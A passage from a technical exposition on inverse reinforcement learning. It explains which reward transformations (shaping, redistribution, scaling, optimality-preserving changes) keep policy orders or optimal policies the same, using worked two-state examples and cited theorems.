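An observer who knows α, γ and P sees π but not V. In one environment, every choice of V gives a reward that fits π, and these rewards differ by averaged shaping. A second environment gives another expression for the same R, with its own policy and unknown values. Setting the two expressions equal gives |S||A| equations in 2|S| unknowns. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch prove that if the environments differ enough in their dynamics or discount, at most one reward fits both, up to an added constant.

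In the two-state example, shaping with Φ(x) = 0 and Φ(y) = 4 turned R0 into (0, 2, −1, −4), and both rewards lead to the same behaviour when going always succeeds. If going fails a quarter of the time, shaping that preserves behaviour would add 1.5 for trying to leave x and −3.5 for trying to leave y. The fixed amounts of 2 and −4 instead make the agent try to leave x more often, and y less often, than it would under R0, so an observer can tell the two rewards apart.

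*Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a necessary and sufficient condition for experts' behaviour in two environments to determine the reward up to a constant. It also covers two agents with the same dynamics but different discounts, and shows that no number of environments is enough if some variable, such as the weather, evolves independently of the agent's actions in all of them. A reward for sunny days, for example, adds the same amount to every policy's return, so it has no effect on behaviour.

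A learner that can choose the environments can do better. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that a learner able to impose any dynamics on a fixed set of states and actions needs only a logarithmic number of experiments to recover the reward as fully as theory allows. If it must choose from a fixed list of environments, choosing each experiment greedily is close to optimal.

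Two environments are often not enough if the reward depends on the next state. Each environment adds at most one equation per state-action pair, so ruling out redistribution takes at least |S| environments. In the game with two outcomes, if the average reward is 1 when the outcomes are equally likely and 2.6 when their probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, the rewards must be 3 and −1. Three outcomes would require a third set of probabilities. Even then, behaviour determines these averages only up to potential shaping. Changing the dynamics can't remove that ambiguity, so the observer needs to see the agent act with a different discount.

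## When two rewards rank all policies alike

Potential shaping, successor redistribution and positive scaling, which multiplies the whole reward by one positive number, all preserve the policy order. Skalse and Abate proved in 2023 that, in a fixed process, only these changes and their combinations do. Their proof also shows how little of a reward function affects the comparison of policies. With 10 states and 4 actions, a reward has 400 entries, but only 30 dimensions affect the policy order.

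### Positive scaling

Positive scaling moves a reward vector R along the ray from the origin through R. Because J(π) = η · R, scaling R by a factor a multiplies every return by a. If a is positive, the ranking of policies stays the same. If a is zero, all policies tie. If a is negative, the ranking reverses. Under −R0, for example, go-stay has the lowest return, −1.5, while stay-go and go-go, which tied for last under R0, tie for first.

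The straight-line distance between two rewards is therefore a poor guide to whether they rank policies the same way. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) points out that R and a large positive multiple of R can be very far apart and still rank all policies alike, while a tiny multiple of R and its negative are very close but rank them in opposite orders.

Scaling can still change the behaviour of an agent that makes mistakes. In the standard Boltzmann rationality model, the agent takes action a in state s with probability proportional to exp(βA*(s, a)), so it takes an action less often the larger that action's slack. Doubling the reward doubles every slack, which has the same effect as doubling β. Under R0 with β = 2, the odds that the agent goes from x instead of staying are e to 1, because staying has slack 1/2. An observer who wrongly assumes β = 1 infers a slack of 1, and so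 infers 2R0, up to shaping. This reward has the wrong scale but still ranks policies correctly. Skalse and Abate prove that a wrong β is the only harmless error of this kind. If the agent follows any other rule whose behaviour the observer can still fit, the inferred reward may rank policies incorrectly.

### The theorem

Two rewards R₁ and R₂ have the same policy order in a fixed process exactly when

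R₂(s, a, s') = c R₁(s, a, s') + γΦ(s') − Φ(s) + Z(s, a, s')

for some positive number c, some potential Φ and some term Z that averages zero over the next states of every state-action pair. The theorem assumes that every state is reachable, meaning that at least one policy has a positive chance of visiting it.

This formula covers any sequence of the three changes. Shaping and redistribution only add terms, so their order doesn't matter. Scaling a shaping term by c gives the shaping term for the potential cΦ, and scaling Z gives another term that averages to zero. For example, shaping R0 with Φ(y) = 4 and then doubling the result is the same as doubling R0 and then shaping with Φ(y) = 8. We can also reverse each change with another of the same kind, so the changes divide all rewards into separate classes, one for each ordering of policies.

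One direction of the theorem follows from earlier results, since none of the three changes alters the order.

For the other direction, suppose that R₁ and R₂ have the same policy order. We first show that J₂ = cJ₁ + b for some c > 0 and some b. The policies with a given return under R₁ form a flat slice through the occupancy polytope. Policies that tie under R₁ also tie under R₂, so the slices are the same for both rewards. Two linear functions with the same slices on a full-dimensional region differ only by a scale factor and an added constant.

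Let L and H be occupancy measures with the lowest and highest returns under R₁, and assume for now that these returns differ.

1. The return of any occupancy measure η lies between those of L and H, so J₁(η) = (1−λ)J₁(L) + λJ₁(H) for some λ from 0 to 1.
2. The mixture (1−λ)L + λH is also an occupancy measure, and it has the same return as η under R₁.
3. It must therefore have the same return as η under R₂, which gives J₂(η) = (1−λ)J₂(L) + λJ₂(H).
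4. Both returns depend linearly on the same λ, so J₂ = cJ₁ + b, where c = [J₂(H) − J₂(L)] / [J₁(H) − J₁(L)]. Both rewards rank H above L, so c is positive.

*Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) uses a similar argument for a single decision, where a policy chooses a response y to an input x. It concludes that the two rewards differ by a positive factor and a term b(x) that depends only on the input. This term corresponds to −Φ(s), because a single decision has no next state to contribute γΦ(s'). For a single decision, averaging two policies' action probabilities also averages their returns. This property usually fails over several steps, so the proof above mixes occupancy measures instead.

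Ranking the deterministic policies alike does not guarantee that two rewards' returns are related by a scale c and a shift b; the rewards must also rank mixtures of policies alike. For example, with one state and three actions, the rewards 3, 2, 1 and 3, 2.5, 1 rank the deterministic policies alike, but no c and b relate their returns.

### From equal returns to equal rewards

The rest of the proof finds all the rewards that give every policy the same return as a given reward does. With n states and m actions, a reward has n²m entries.

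1. Let R₃ be cR₁ with the constant (1−γ)b added to every entry. This addition is a form of shaping and raises every return by b, so R₂ and R₃ give each policy the same return.
2. The difference D = R₂ − R₃ then satisfies η · D = 0 for every occupancy measure η. Each linearly independent occupancy measure reduces the dimension of the space of possible D by 1.
3. The polytope has dimension n(m−1). The flat set that contains it misses the origin, because the entries of every occupancy measure sum to 1/(1−γ). There are therefore n(m−1) + 1 independent occupancy measures, which leaves n²m − n(m−1) − 1 dimensions for D.
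4. Redistribution terms give every policy a return of zero, and they account for nm(n−1) of these dimensions. Shaping terms also do so if their potential averages zero over the start distribution, and they account for n − 1 more.
5. No term except zero belongs to both families, because redistribution leaves the value of every state unchanged and a nonzero potential doesn't. Their dimensions therefore add up to nm(n−1) + n − 1, which equals the total in step 3. Together they fill the space, so D is the sum of a shaping term and a redistribution term.

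In the two-state example, R0 = (0, 0, 1, 0) lists the rewards for staying in x, going from x, staying in y and going from y. The reward (−1, −3, 4, 3), listed in the same order, gives the four policies returns of 3, 0, 4.5 and 0, which are three times their returns under R0. So c = 3 and b = 0, and subtracting 3R0 leaves (−1, −3, 1, 3).

The theorem implies that this remainder is a shaping term. Since shaping lowers each state's value by that state's potential, we can find the potential from the values of any policy. Under the remainder, staying forever is worth −2 in x and 2 in y, so Φ(x) = 2 and Φ(y) = −2. This potential gives 1/2 · (−2) − 2 = −3 for going from x to y and 1/2 · 2 + 2 = 3 for going from y to x, as required. The potential also averages zero over the two start states.

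### Unreachable states and indifferent rewards

The theorem fails if some state is unreachable. Suppose we add a third state z to the two-state process, one that the agent never starts in or moves to. Swapping the rewards of two actions in z then doesn't change any return. But if the swap changes which action is better in z, no combination of scaling, shaping and redistribution can produce it, because all of them preserve the ranking of actions in every state. Skalse and colleagues note in *STARC* that we can delete unreachable states.

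The proof also assumed that R₁ gives different returns to at least two policies. If R₁ gives every policy the same return, then so does any R₂ that ranks the policies the same way. The two returns then differ by a constant, and the rest of the proof works with c = 1. The theorem still holds, but c is no longer unique, because any positive number would work.

These indifferent rewards form a single class, made up of all sums of shaping and redistribution terms. With 10 states and 4 actions, this class is a 370-dimensional linear space. Every other class consists of the positive multiples of one reward, plus any indifferent reward, so it forms half of a 371-dimensional space. The indifferent rewards are the boundary of that half, and the rewards that reverse the policy order are on the other side. Rewards that produce a given order can therefore be arbitrarily close to rewards that produce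 the opposite order.

### How many dimensions matter

| Part of the reward | Dimensions | 10 states, 4 actions | Two-state example |
|---|---|---|---|
| all entries | n²m | 400 | 8 |
| successor redistribution | nm(n−1) | 360 | 4 |
| potential shaping | n | 10 | 2 |
| left to compare policies | n(m−1) | 30 | 2 |
| left after positive scaling | n(m−1) − 1 | 29 | 1 |

The number of reward dimensions that can affect how policies are ranked equals the dimension of the occupancy-measure polytope. Positive scaling removes one more, because only the direction of the remaining reward vector affects the ranking.

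In the larger example, a reward that depends only on the state and action has 40 entries, and 30 dimensions still affect how it ranks policies. If the reward also depends on the next state, the share of dimensions that affect the ranking shrinks as the number of states grows. With 100 states and 4 actions, only 300 of 40,000 dimensions affect it.

Skalse and colleagues compare this with a one-off choice among lotteries over a fixed set of outcomes, where preferences determine the utilities of the outcomes up to a positive factor and an added constant. The constant doesn't affect preferences because the probabilities in any lottery satisfy one equation, which is that they sum to 1. Occupancy measures satisfy n flow equations, one per state, so a potential with n values replaces the single constant.

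### Two numbers that fix the order

Let the state-action rewards in the two-state example be (r₁, r₂, r₃, r₄). In the kite's coordinates, the occupancy measure is (1 + v − 2u, u, 1 + u − 2v, v). Taking the dot product and collecting terms gives

J = r₁ + r₃ + g₁u + g₂v, where g = (r₂ − 2r₁ + r₃, r₄ − 2r₃ + r₁)

The sum r₁ + r₃ is the same for every policy, so only g affects how policies compare. Two rewards order all policies the same way exactly when their vectors g point in the same direction or are both zero.

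To check that shaping leaves g fixed, let Φ(x) = p and Φ(y) = q. Shaping adds −p/2 to r₁, q/2 − p to r₂, −q/2 to r₃ and p/2 − q to r₄. The first entry of g changes by (q/2 − p) + p − q/2 = 0, and the second by (p/2 − q) + q − p/2 = 0. For R0, g = (1, −2), and the shaped reward (0, 2, −1, −4) has the same g. Adding a one-way bonus of b to R0 for going from x gives g = (1 + b, −2), which points in a different direction unless b = 0.

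Except for the order that ranks all policies equally, each policy order therefore corresponds to one angle of g. Two corners of the kite tie when g is perpendicular to the line between them. The four corners form six pairs, and each pair ties for two opposite directions of g. These 12 directions divide the circle into 12 arcs, so only 12 strict rankings of the deterministic policies are possible. Within an arc, the ranking of deterministic policies stays the same, but any change of angle alters the ranking of some policies that randomise.

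Watching an optimal agent is therefore never enough to determine the policy order. There are infinitely many angles but only finitely many sets of optimal actions, as Skalse and Abate observe for the general case.

The vector g also doesn't depend on where the agent starts. If the agent always starts in x, the occupancy measure is (2 + v − 2u, u, u − 2v, v), and the return is 2r₁ + g₁u + g₂v, with the same g as before. The order of policies can change with the start distribution, because the region of possible (u, v) changes. But Skalse and Abate note that if two rewards order policies the same way for one start distribution, and every state is reachable from it, they do so for all start distributions. This follows from the theorem, since none of the three changes depends on the start distribution. Agreement on optimal policies alone may not carry over to other start distributions, as the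 earlier comparison of R0 with a reward of 1 for staying in either state showed.

### Canonical forms

A canonical form picks one representative from each set of equivalent rewards, so we can test whether two rewards are equivalent by comparing their representatives. Skalse and colleagues require the map from rewards to representatives to be linear and to change a reward only by shaping and redistribution. It must also give two rewards the same representative exactly when they differ only by these changes. Dividing each nonzero representative by its length then removes scale, so every reward maps either to a point on a unit sphere or to the zero reward at its centre, which represents indifference. Skalse and colleagues use such forms to define distances between rewards.

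One canonical form of a reward is its projection onto the directions parallel to the occupancy polytope, the same projection used earlier to remove shaping. It is the shortest vector that shaping and redistribution can produce from that reward. In the two-state example, these directions are spanned by (−2, 1, 1, 0), along which u rises, and (1, 0, −2, 1), along which v rises. The two entries of g are the reward's dot products with these vectors.

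Another form subtracts the values of a fixed policy π. It replaces each reward with

E[R(s, a, s') + γV^π(s')] − V^π(s)

which is the advantage A^π(s, a). The average over next states removes redistribution, and the value terms remove shaping. If π always stays, then V^π(x) = 2r₁ and V^π(y) = 2r₃, so the representative is (0, g₁, 0, g₂). The entries of g are therefore the advantages of going over always staying, in x and in y. Under R0, going once from x and then staying for ever gains 1, while going once from y loses 2.

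Subtracting values is easier than projecting in a large environment because, as Skalse and colleagues point out, it needs only an estimate of V^π and samples of next states, not the transition probabilities. Any policy π will do, provided that we use the same one for every reward.

If we subtract the optimal values instead, every entry becomes the optimal advantage, which is minus the slack. *MDP Geometry, Normalization and Reward Balancing Solvers* (2024) introduced this version. *On Reward-Balancing Methods for Reinforcement Learning* (Baroncini, Gharesifard and Notarstefano, 2026) proves that every shaping class of state-action rewards contains exactly one reward of this form, the one whose largest entry in each state is zero.

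| Reward equivalent to R0 | stay in x | go from x | stay in y | go from y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R0 itself | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| projection | −0.2 | −0.1 | 0.7 | −0.4 |
| minus the values of stay-stay | 0 | 1 | 0 | −2 |
| minus the optimal values | −0.5 | 0 | 0 | −1.5 |

All four have g = (1, −2). But subtracting the optimal values is not a linear map, because the optimal policy depends on the reward. For −R0, the optimal values are zero in both states, so this form leaves (0, 0, −1, 0) unchanged. Adding it to the last row of the table doesn't give zero, although R0 and −R0 add up to zero. This form therefore doesn't meet the definition in *STARC*, but it is useful for planning, since an agent that always takes a zero-reward action is optimal. The methods that Baroncini and colleagues study shape a reward repeatedly until it reaches this form.

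### When a constant matters

We can safely replace a reward with its representative when we compare policies under that reward alone. The replacement may not be safe when we compare returns across several rewards, because shaping can shift each reward's returns by a different constant.

Liu, Summa and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior-Discriminative Reward Shaping for Reward-Robust Reinforcement Learning*, use canonical forms to train policies that do well under the worst reward in a set of plausible ones. Noise in the estimates can make a search for this worst reward waste effort on changes that only amount to shaping, so they search only among rewards in canonical form.

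Suppose two actions lead to the same next state and have rewards r₁ and r₂, each between 0 and 1. Only the difference d = r₁ − r₂ affects how policies rank, so we can represent each pair of rewards by (d, 0), which subtracts r₂ from both, or by the projection (d/2, −d/2), which subtracts their mean.

Suppose we evaluate only this one decision. With the original rewards, every policy has a worst-case return of 0, because both rewards may be 0. If we replace the pairs with (d, 0), the worst-case return is −1 for always taking the first action and 0 for always taking the second. If we use (d/2, −d/2) instead, choosing between the actions with a fair coin gives the best worst-case return. Each replacement preserves the policy order for every individual reward, but it changes which policy has the best worst case.

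Liu and colleagues avoid this problem by requiring potentials to average zero over the start distribution, which keeps every return the same. In the example, any constant subtracted from the first reward must then be added back to later rewards, adjusted for discounting. They prove that, under this restriction, searching only among representatives leaves every policy's worst-case return unchanged.

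## All the rewards that share the same optimal policies

In the two-state example, let R1 = (0, 2, 1, 0), which is R0 with a bonus of 2 for going from x to y. Go-stay is the only optimal policy under each reward. But stay-stay beats go-go under R0 (1 to 0) and loses to it under R1 (1 to 2). Shaping, successor redistribution and positive scaling never change the order of two policies, so no combination of them turns R0 into R1. The set of rewards that share the same optimal policies is therefore larger than the set that share the same policy order.

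The rewards that share the same optimal policies form a cone, which consists of every reward we can build by choosing new optimal values and new slacks. We assume below that every state has a positive start probability. The next section covers states that an optimal policy never visits.

### Normal cones

The normal cone of a face is the set of all rewards for which every point of that face is optimal. For a face F, it contains each reward R with

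η · R ≥ η' · R for every η in F and every η' in the polytope

The set is a cone because if R satisfies these inequalities, so does any positive multiple of R. Adding the inequalities for two rewards shows that their sum is also in the cone.

Normal cones overlap. The zero reward belongs to all of them, and a reward that makes a whole side of the kite optimal belongs to the cones of that side and of both its ends. To remove the overlap, we keep, for each face F, only the rewards for which F is the entire set of optimal points. These rewards form the relative interior of F's cone (we need the relative interior because some cones are flat). Every reward has exactly one set of optimal points, and that set is a face, so every reward lies in exactly one of these relative interiors. Two rewards therefore have the same optimal policies exactly when they lie in the same relative interior.

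A polytope has finitely many faces, so there are finitely many such families. Each corresponds to choosing which actions are optimal in each state, with at least one per state. The two-state example has 3 · 3 = 9 families, one for each corner, one for each side and one for the whole kite. With 10 states and 4 actions there are 15¹⁰, or about 577 billion.

### The four cones of the two-state example

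In the kite's coordinates the return is r₁ + r₃ + g₁u + g₂v, so only g affects which policy is best. Leaving out the common term r₁ + r₃, stay-stay scores 0, go-stay scores g₁/2, stay-go scores g₂/2 and go-go scores g₁ + g₂. Go-stay is at least as good as stay-stay when g₁ ≥ 0, and at least as good as go-go when g₂ ≤ −g₁/2. It is then automatically at least as good as stay-go, because g₂ ≤ 0 ≤ g₁. The same comparisons for the other corners give:

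| Optimal policy | Condition on g | Slacks of the actions it does not take |
|---|---|---|
| stay-stay | g₁ ≤ 0 and g₂ ≤ 0 | go in x: −g₁; go in y: −g₂ |
| go-stay | g₁ ≥ 0 and g₂ ≤ −g₁/2 | stay in x: g₁/2; go in y: −g₂ − g₁/2 |
| stay-go | g₂ ≥ 0 and g₁ ≤ −g₂/2 | go in x: −g₁ − g₂/2; stay in y: g₂/2 |
| go-go | g₁ ≥ −g₂/2 and g₂ ≥ −g₁/2 | stay in x: (2g₁ + g₂)/3; stay in y: (g₁ + 2g₂)/3 |

In every row, the condition on g just requires both slacks to be at least zero.

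The boundary between two cones is perpendicular to the side of the kite joining their corners. The cone for go-stay lies between the directions (0, −1) and (2, −1), which are perpendicular to the sides leading to stay-stay and go-go, respectively. Sharper corners have wider cones. The kite's angle at go-go is about 37°, so the cone there spans about 143°, compared with about 63° at go-stay.

For R0, g = (1, −2), and for R1, g = (3, −2). Both vectors lie inside the cone for go-stay. Raising the bonus from 2 to 3 moves g to (4, −2), which is on the boundary between the cones for go-stay and go-go.

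### Choosing new values and new slacks

Skalse and colleagues describe the family algebraically. In their definition, R' results from R by an optimality-preserving transformation if some function Ψ of the state satisfies

E[R'(s, a, s') + γΨ(s')] ≤ Ψ(s) for every s and a

with equality exactly when a is optimal in s under R. We can read this as a recipe for building R':

1. Choose any number Ψ(s) for each state.
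2. Choose a slack k(s, a) for each action: zero if the action is optimal under R, and any positive number otherwise.
3. Set the average reward for taking a in s to Ψ(s) − γE[Ψ(s')] − k(s, a), and divide it among the next states in any way that keeps this average.

For example, start from R0 and choose Ψ(x) = 10 and Ψ(y) = −4, with a slack of 1 for staying in x and 2 for going from y. The recipe gives:

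- staying in x: 10 − 5 − 1 = 4;
- going from x: 10 + 2 − 0 = 12;
- staying in y: −4 + 2 − 0 = −2;
- going from y: −4 − 5 − 2 = −11.

The reward (4, 12, −2, −11) is very different from R0, and staying in y now gives a reward of −2 per step, but go-stay is still the only optimal policy. Its value is 12 + 1/2 · (−4) = 10 from x and −4 from y, as we chose.

The proof that the recipe always works rests on the Bellman optimality equation, which says that the optimal value of a state is the largest action value available there. Every state has at least one optimal action under R, and the inequality above is an equality for that action. So

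Ψ(s) = max over a of E[R'(s, a, s') + γΨ(s')]

This is the Bellman optimality equation for R'. It has only one solution, because if two solutions differed by at most D in every state, they would also differ by at most γD, and repeating the argument shrinks the bound to zero. Ψ is therefore the optimal value function of R', and k(s, a) is the slack of a in s under R'. The actions with zero slack are the ones that were optimal under R, so R and R' have the same optimal policies.

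Conversely, suppose R and R' have the same optimal policies, and let Ψ be the optimal value function of R'. The inequality then holds for every action, with equality exactly for the actions that are optimal under R', which are also the optimal actions under R. So every pair of rewards with the same optimal policies satisfies the definition.

### Why the two descriptions agree

The average reward in step 3 of the recipe is a shaping term with potential −Ψ, minus the slack. Taking the dot product with an occupancy measure turns the shaping term into a constant, by the flow equations:

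J(π) = Σ μ(s)Ψ(s) − Σ η(s, a) k(s, a)

The first sum is the return of an optimal policy. The second is the policy's shortfall, the amount by which its return falls below the optimum. Each time the policy takes action a in state s, it loses k(s, a), discounted at the same rate as rewards.

| Policy | η(x, stay) | η(y, go) | Shortfall under R0 | Shortfall under R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| go-stay | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
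| stay-stay | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| go-go | 0 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| stay-go | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 |

The slack of staying in x rises from 0.5 under R0 to 1.5 under R1, while the slack of going from y falls from 1.5 to 0.5. This reverses the ranking of stay-stay and go-go.

The shortfall formula connects the recipe to the normal cones. If the slacks are zero for the actions a face permits and nonnegative for the rest, no policy outperforms the points of the face, so the reward is in the face's normal cone. If the slacks for all other actions are strictly positive, only points of the face have zero shortfall, so the reward is in the cone's interior. Conversely, every reward in the cone has this form, with its own optimal values as Ψ. Changing Ψ moves a reward along the shaping directions, and the slacks determine its position in the cone.

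With 10 states, 4 actions and a reward that has only one optimal policy, the recipe has 10 free values and 30 free slacks, which together cover all 40 dimensions of the state-action rewards. The slacks must be positive but are otherwise unrestricted, so any small enough change to the reward keeps the policy optimal. Preserving the policy order leaves only 11 dimensions, 10 for shaping and one for scaling.

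The slacks also reduce the test for optimality to 30 inequalities in this example, one for each action that the policy does not take. Each inequality compares the policy with one that differs from it in a single state, so an edge joins their two corners. Using the definition of the normal cone directly would require comparing the policy's corner with every other point, or at least with the roughly one million other corners.

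If no slack grows by more than a factor of C, then by the formula no policy's shortfall does either. From R0 to R1 the largest factor is 3, so a policy within 0.1 of the optimum under R0 is within 0.3 under R1. Stay-stay's shortfall triples exactly. No single C works for the whole family, because the recipe allows slacks of any size.

### Equal sets of best actions, unequal advantages

Skalse and Abate repeat the theorem in their 2024 paper, but one of the supporting proofs contains a slip. They argue that optimality-preserving transformations can be reversed and combined because each one leaves the optimal advantage function A* unchanged. R0 and R1 are a counterexample, since A* is minus the slack and their slacks differ. Requiring A* to stay the same would allow only shaping and redistribution, and would rule out even doubling the reward. The conclusion still holds because the proof needs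 only the sets of best actions to agree, and set equality is symmetric and transitive.

The difference between slacks and sets of best actions matters for learning from demonstrations. A perfectly optimal demonstrator reveals only which slacks are zero, but one who makes mistakes can also reveal the size of the others. At x, a Boltzmann agent with β = 2 chooses the better action with odds of about 2.7 to 1 under R0 and about 20 to 1 under R1. Skalse and colleagues prove that if the demonstrator is a Boltzmann agent and we know β, its policy determines the reward up to shaping and redistribution.

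An optimal demonstrator reveals the full set of optimal actions only by using all of them. Skalse and colleagues assume that the demonstrator does so, and call such a policy maximally supportive. Without this assumption, an action that the demonstrator never takes might still be optimal, and the rewards that fit the demonstrations form the whole normal cone instead of only its interior. Wrongly making the assumption does little harm if the aim is to act well, because the learner may treat some optimal actions as inferior but will not treat an inferior action as optimal.

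They also assume that the demonstrator's choice among optimal policies depends only on which actions are optimal. Otherwise, a demonstrator could in principle encode the entire reward function in the decimal digits of one action's probability.

### Why the starting reward matters

We can add a given shaping term to any reward without changing its optimal policies. Other additions may preserve the optimal policies of one reward in a cone but not those of another reward in the same cone. For example, the bonus of 2 that turns R0 into R1 leaves go-stay optimal. R0/2 = (0, 0, 0.5, 0) has the same policy order as R0, but adding the same bonus to it gives go-stay a return of 1.75 and go-go a return of 2, so go-stay is no longer optimal.

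The slacks give an exact test for any added term F. Suppose π is the only optimal policy under R. Advantages relative to a fixed policy are linear in the reward, so π remains the only optimal policy after we add F exactly when

A^π(s, a), computed with F as the reward, is less than k(s, a) for every action that π does not take

With a bonus of b for going from x to y, an agent that follows go-stay receives b if it starts in x and 0 if it starts in y. An agent in y that goes to x once and then resumes go-stay gains b/2 from the bonus. This is less than the slack of 3/2 when b is below 3, the threshold found earlier. Staying in x for a step only delays the bonus, so it sets no upper limit on b.

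The freedom to change a reward without changing its optimal policies also depends on how many optimal policies it has. The zero reward, which makes every policy optimal, allows only shaping and redistribution. If a reward has a single optimal policy, it can change in any direction, up to a limit set by its slacks.

Wu and colleagues use such limits in reward design, where a leader offers extra rewards to influence a follower. For example, a network defender places decoys to mislead an attacker. They divide the possible offers into regions according to the follower's best response, and define an offer's margin as the total amount its rewards can change, in any direction, without the offer leaving its region. If the best response in that region gives the leader the best achievable payoff, the leader still receives it when the follower misperceives the extra rewards by less than the margin in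 total.

If all four rewards in the two-state example can vary, R0 has a margin of 1/2, because raising the reward for staying in x by 1/2 removes that action's slack. R1 has a margin of 1/3, because lowering the reward for staying in y by 1/3 makes go-go equally good. The bonus makes staying in x less attractive but moves the reward closer to the boundary where go-go is also optimal.

### Ng and Russell's inequalities

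Ng and Russell's characterisation, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, of the rewards that make a policy optimal covers rewards R(s) that depend only on the current state. Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a set of lecture slides, derives it from Bellman optimality. An optimal action maximises R(s) plus the discounted value of the next state. R(s) is the same for every action, so it drops out of the comparison. The policy π is therefore optimal exactly when

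Σ P(s' | s, π(s)) V^π(s') ≥ Σ P(s' | s, a) V^π(s') for every s and a

For a fixed policy π, V^π is linear in the reward, so these inequalities are linear in R. Subtracting the right-hand side from the left-hand side and multiplying the result by γ gives the advantage of π's action over a. The inequalities therefore require every slack, computed with the values of π in place of Ψ, to be at least zero.

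In the two-state example, let the reward be p in x and q in y, whatever the action. Under go-stay, V(y) = 2q and V(x) = p + q. The policy moves to y from either state, so both inequalities require V(y) ≥ V(x), which means q ≥ p.

State rewards give g = (q − p, p − q), which always lies on the line through (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Half of this line is in the cone for go-stay and the other half is in the cone for stay-go. No state reward can make stay-stay or go-go the only optimal policy, because the agent either prefers one state or is indifferent between them. Skalse and Abate extend the characterisation to rewards that depend on the state, the action and the next state, for which each of the four policies can be the only optimal one.

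### Reward balancing and the normal form

Subtracting the optimal values from a reward leaves the negated slacks, the normal form that reward-balancing methods aim for. Baroncini and colleagues prove that every state-action reward corresponds to exactly one pair of a normal-form reward and an optimal value function, and that this pair varies continuously with the reward. We can therefore run the recipe in reverse to get Ψ and the slacks from any reward, and then recover the reward from them.

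The normal-form rewards divide into pieces, one for each deterministic policy. The piece for π contains the rewards that are zero for π's actions and at most zero for all others. In the two-state example, each piece is a quarter-plane with two slacks as coordinates. R0 becomes (−0.5, 0, 0, −1.5) and R1 becomes (−1.5, 0, 0, −0.5), and both lie in the piece for go-stay. The four quarter-planes join along their edges in the same cyclic order as the four cones of g.

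The normal form is linear within each cone, though not over the whole space of rewards. If two rewards share an optimal policy, adding the rewards also adds their optimal values and their slacks. For example, R0 + R1 = (0, 2, 2, 0) has an optimal value of 4 in both states and a slack of 2 for both staying in x and going from y.

### Sets of feasible rewards

Recent work on inverse reinforcement learning often keeps the feasible set, meaning all the rewards that fit the demonstrations, instead of selecting one at the start. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) defines this set for an optimal demonstrator as the normal cone at the demonstrator's occupancy measure, restricted to non-negative rewards that sum to 1, which fixes the scale. To compute the set, the paper treats the reward and a value function v as unknowns and imposes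 two conditions. The first requires v(s) − γE[v(s')] to be at least the reward for every action, so the slack, which is the difference between the two, is never negative. The second requires the average of v over start states to equal the demonstrator's return, which then makes the slack zero for every state-action pair the demonstrator visits.

They then consider suboptimal demonstrators, whose returns each fall short of the optimum by at most a known ε. They replace the equality with the condition that v, averaged over the start distribution, exceeds the demonstrator's return by at most ε, and keep the rewards that satisfy the conditions for all demonstrators.

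A suboptimal demonstrator with a known bound on its shortfall can help distinguish rewards that an optimal demonstrator alone cannot. After rescaling, R0 is unchanged and R1 becomes R1/3. An optimal go-stay demonstrator is consistent with both. Suppose a second demonstrator plays go-go, and its return is known to be at most 0.4 below the optimum. Its shortfall is 1.5 under R0 and 1/6 under R1/3, so the bound rules out R0 but not R1/3.

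Kim and colleagues show that a new demonstrator must shrink the feasible set if ε is less than the share of the demonstrator's visits that go to new state-action pairs, divided by the number of pairs already seen. Half of go-go's visits are to a new pair, going from y, and go-stay has already covered two pairs, so the limit is 1/4 on their scale. They multiply returns by 1−γ, which makes their shortfalls half the size of those here. The limit here is therefore 1/2, and an ε of 0.4 is small enough.

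They also prove that a learner can recover the optimal demonstrator's feasible set from suboptimal demonstrators with good enough coverage, even if none of them is close to optimal. The guarantee relies on valid and fairly tight limits on the demonstrators' shortfalls. If a stated limit is too low, the method may discard the true reward. Adding demonstrators never rules out the constant reward, under which all policies are optimal, so the learner still needs a rule for choosing a reward from the set.

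Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, choose the average reward in a bounded subset of the feasible set. Return is linear in the reward, so planning with this average reward in a new environment gives a policy that maximises the average return over the subset.

The result depends on how we bound the set. A common choice is to let each reward range from −1 to 1, with all combinations equally likely. Lazzati and Metelli show that this can favour some policies over others. Integrating over the four rewards in the two-state example, we find that stay-stay is optimal for 5/36 of the combinations (about 14%), while each of the other three policies is optimal for 31/108 (about 29%). This seemingly neutral assumption therefore makes stay-stay about half as likely to be optimal as any other policy before we have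 seen any behaviour.

They fix this by bounding the optimal values and the slacks instead. In these coordinates, every policy's cone has the same shape. Converting back to rewards multiplies volumes by a factor that depends on the policy. The factors for stay-stay, go-stay, stay-go and go-go are in the ratio 1 : 2 : 2 : 3. They adjust the bound on the values to cancel this factor, so each deterministic policy gets the same volume.

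Positive and negative values then cancel in the average reward, and every action that the demonstrator avoids has the same average slack. After rescaling, the average reward is therefore 1 for each demonstrated action and 0 for every other action in the states that the demonstrator visits. For go-stay this gives (0, 1, 1, 0), which is also the average of R0 and R1. A Boltzmann demonstrator's behaviour already determines the slacks, so only the values need averaging, and the result is the normal form up to scale.

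Such a reward mostly leads the agent to repeat the demonstrated actions. Lazzati and Metelli tested it on a 10 × 10 grid where the new environment reversed the effect of every arrow, and the resulting policies repeated the demonstrator's actions as far as possible. This may not serve the demonstrator's purpose. For example, if the two actions in the two-state example swap effects but keep their rewards, "stay" moves the agent and "go" keeps it in place. Planning with (0, 1, 1, 0) again gives go-stay, which now has a return of 0.5 under R0, while the best policy, stay-stay, has a return of 1. The average reward is a reasonable choice when nothing else is known about the demonstrator's aims, but it can't recover the slacks that optimal behaviour leaves undetermined.

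## Ties, unvisited states and sets of policies that no reward singles out

Most of the rewards so far have had a single optimal policy, and the agent could usually start in any state. But a reward on the boundary between two normal cones makes several policies optimal, and if the agent can't start in every state, an optimal policy may never visit some of them. The shape of the polytope also limits which sets of policies a reward can single out.

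### Ties

Suppose going from y has reward −1 and every other action has reward 0. The reward vector is (0, 0, 0, −1), with g = (0, −1), and the return in the kite's coordinates is −v. The return is largest where v = 0, which is the side of the kite from stay-stay to go-stay. All policies that always stay in y therefore tie, including those that randomise in x.

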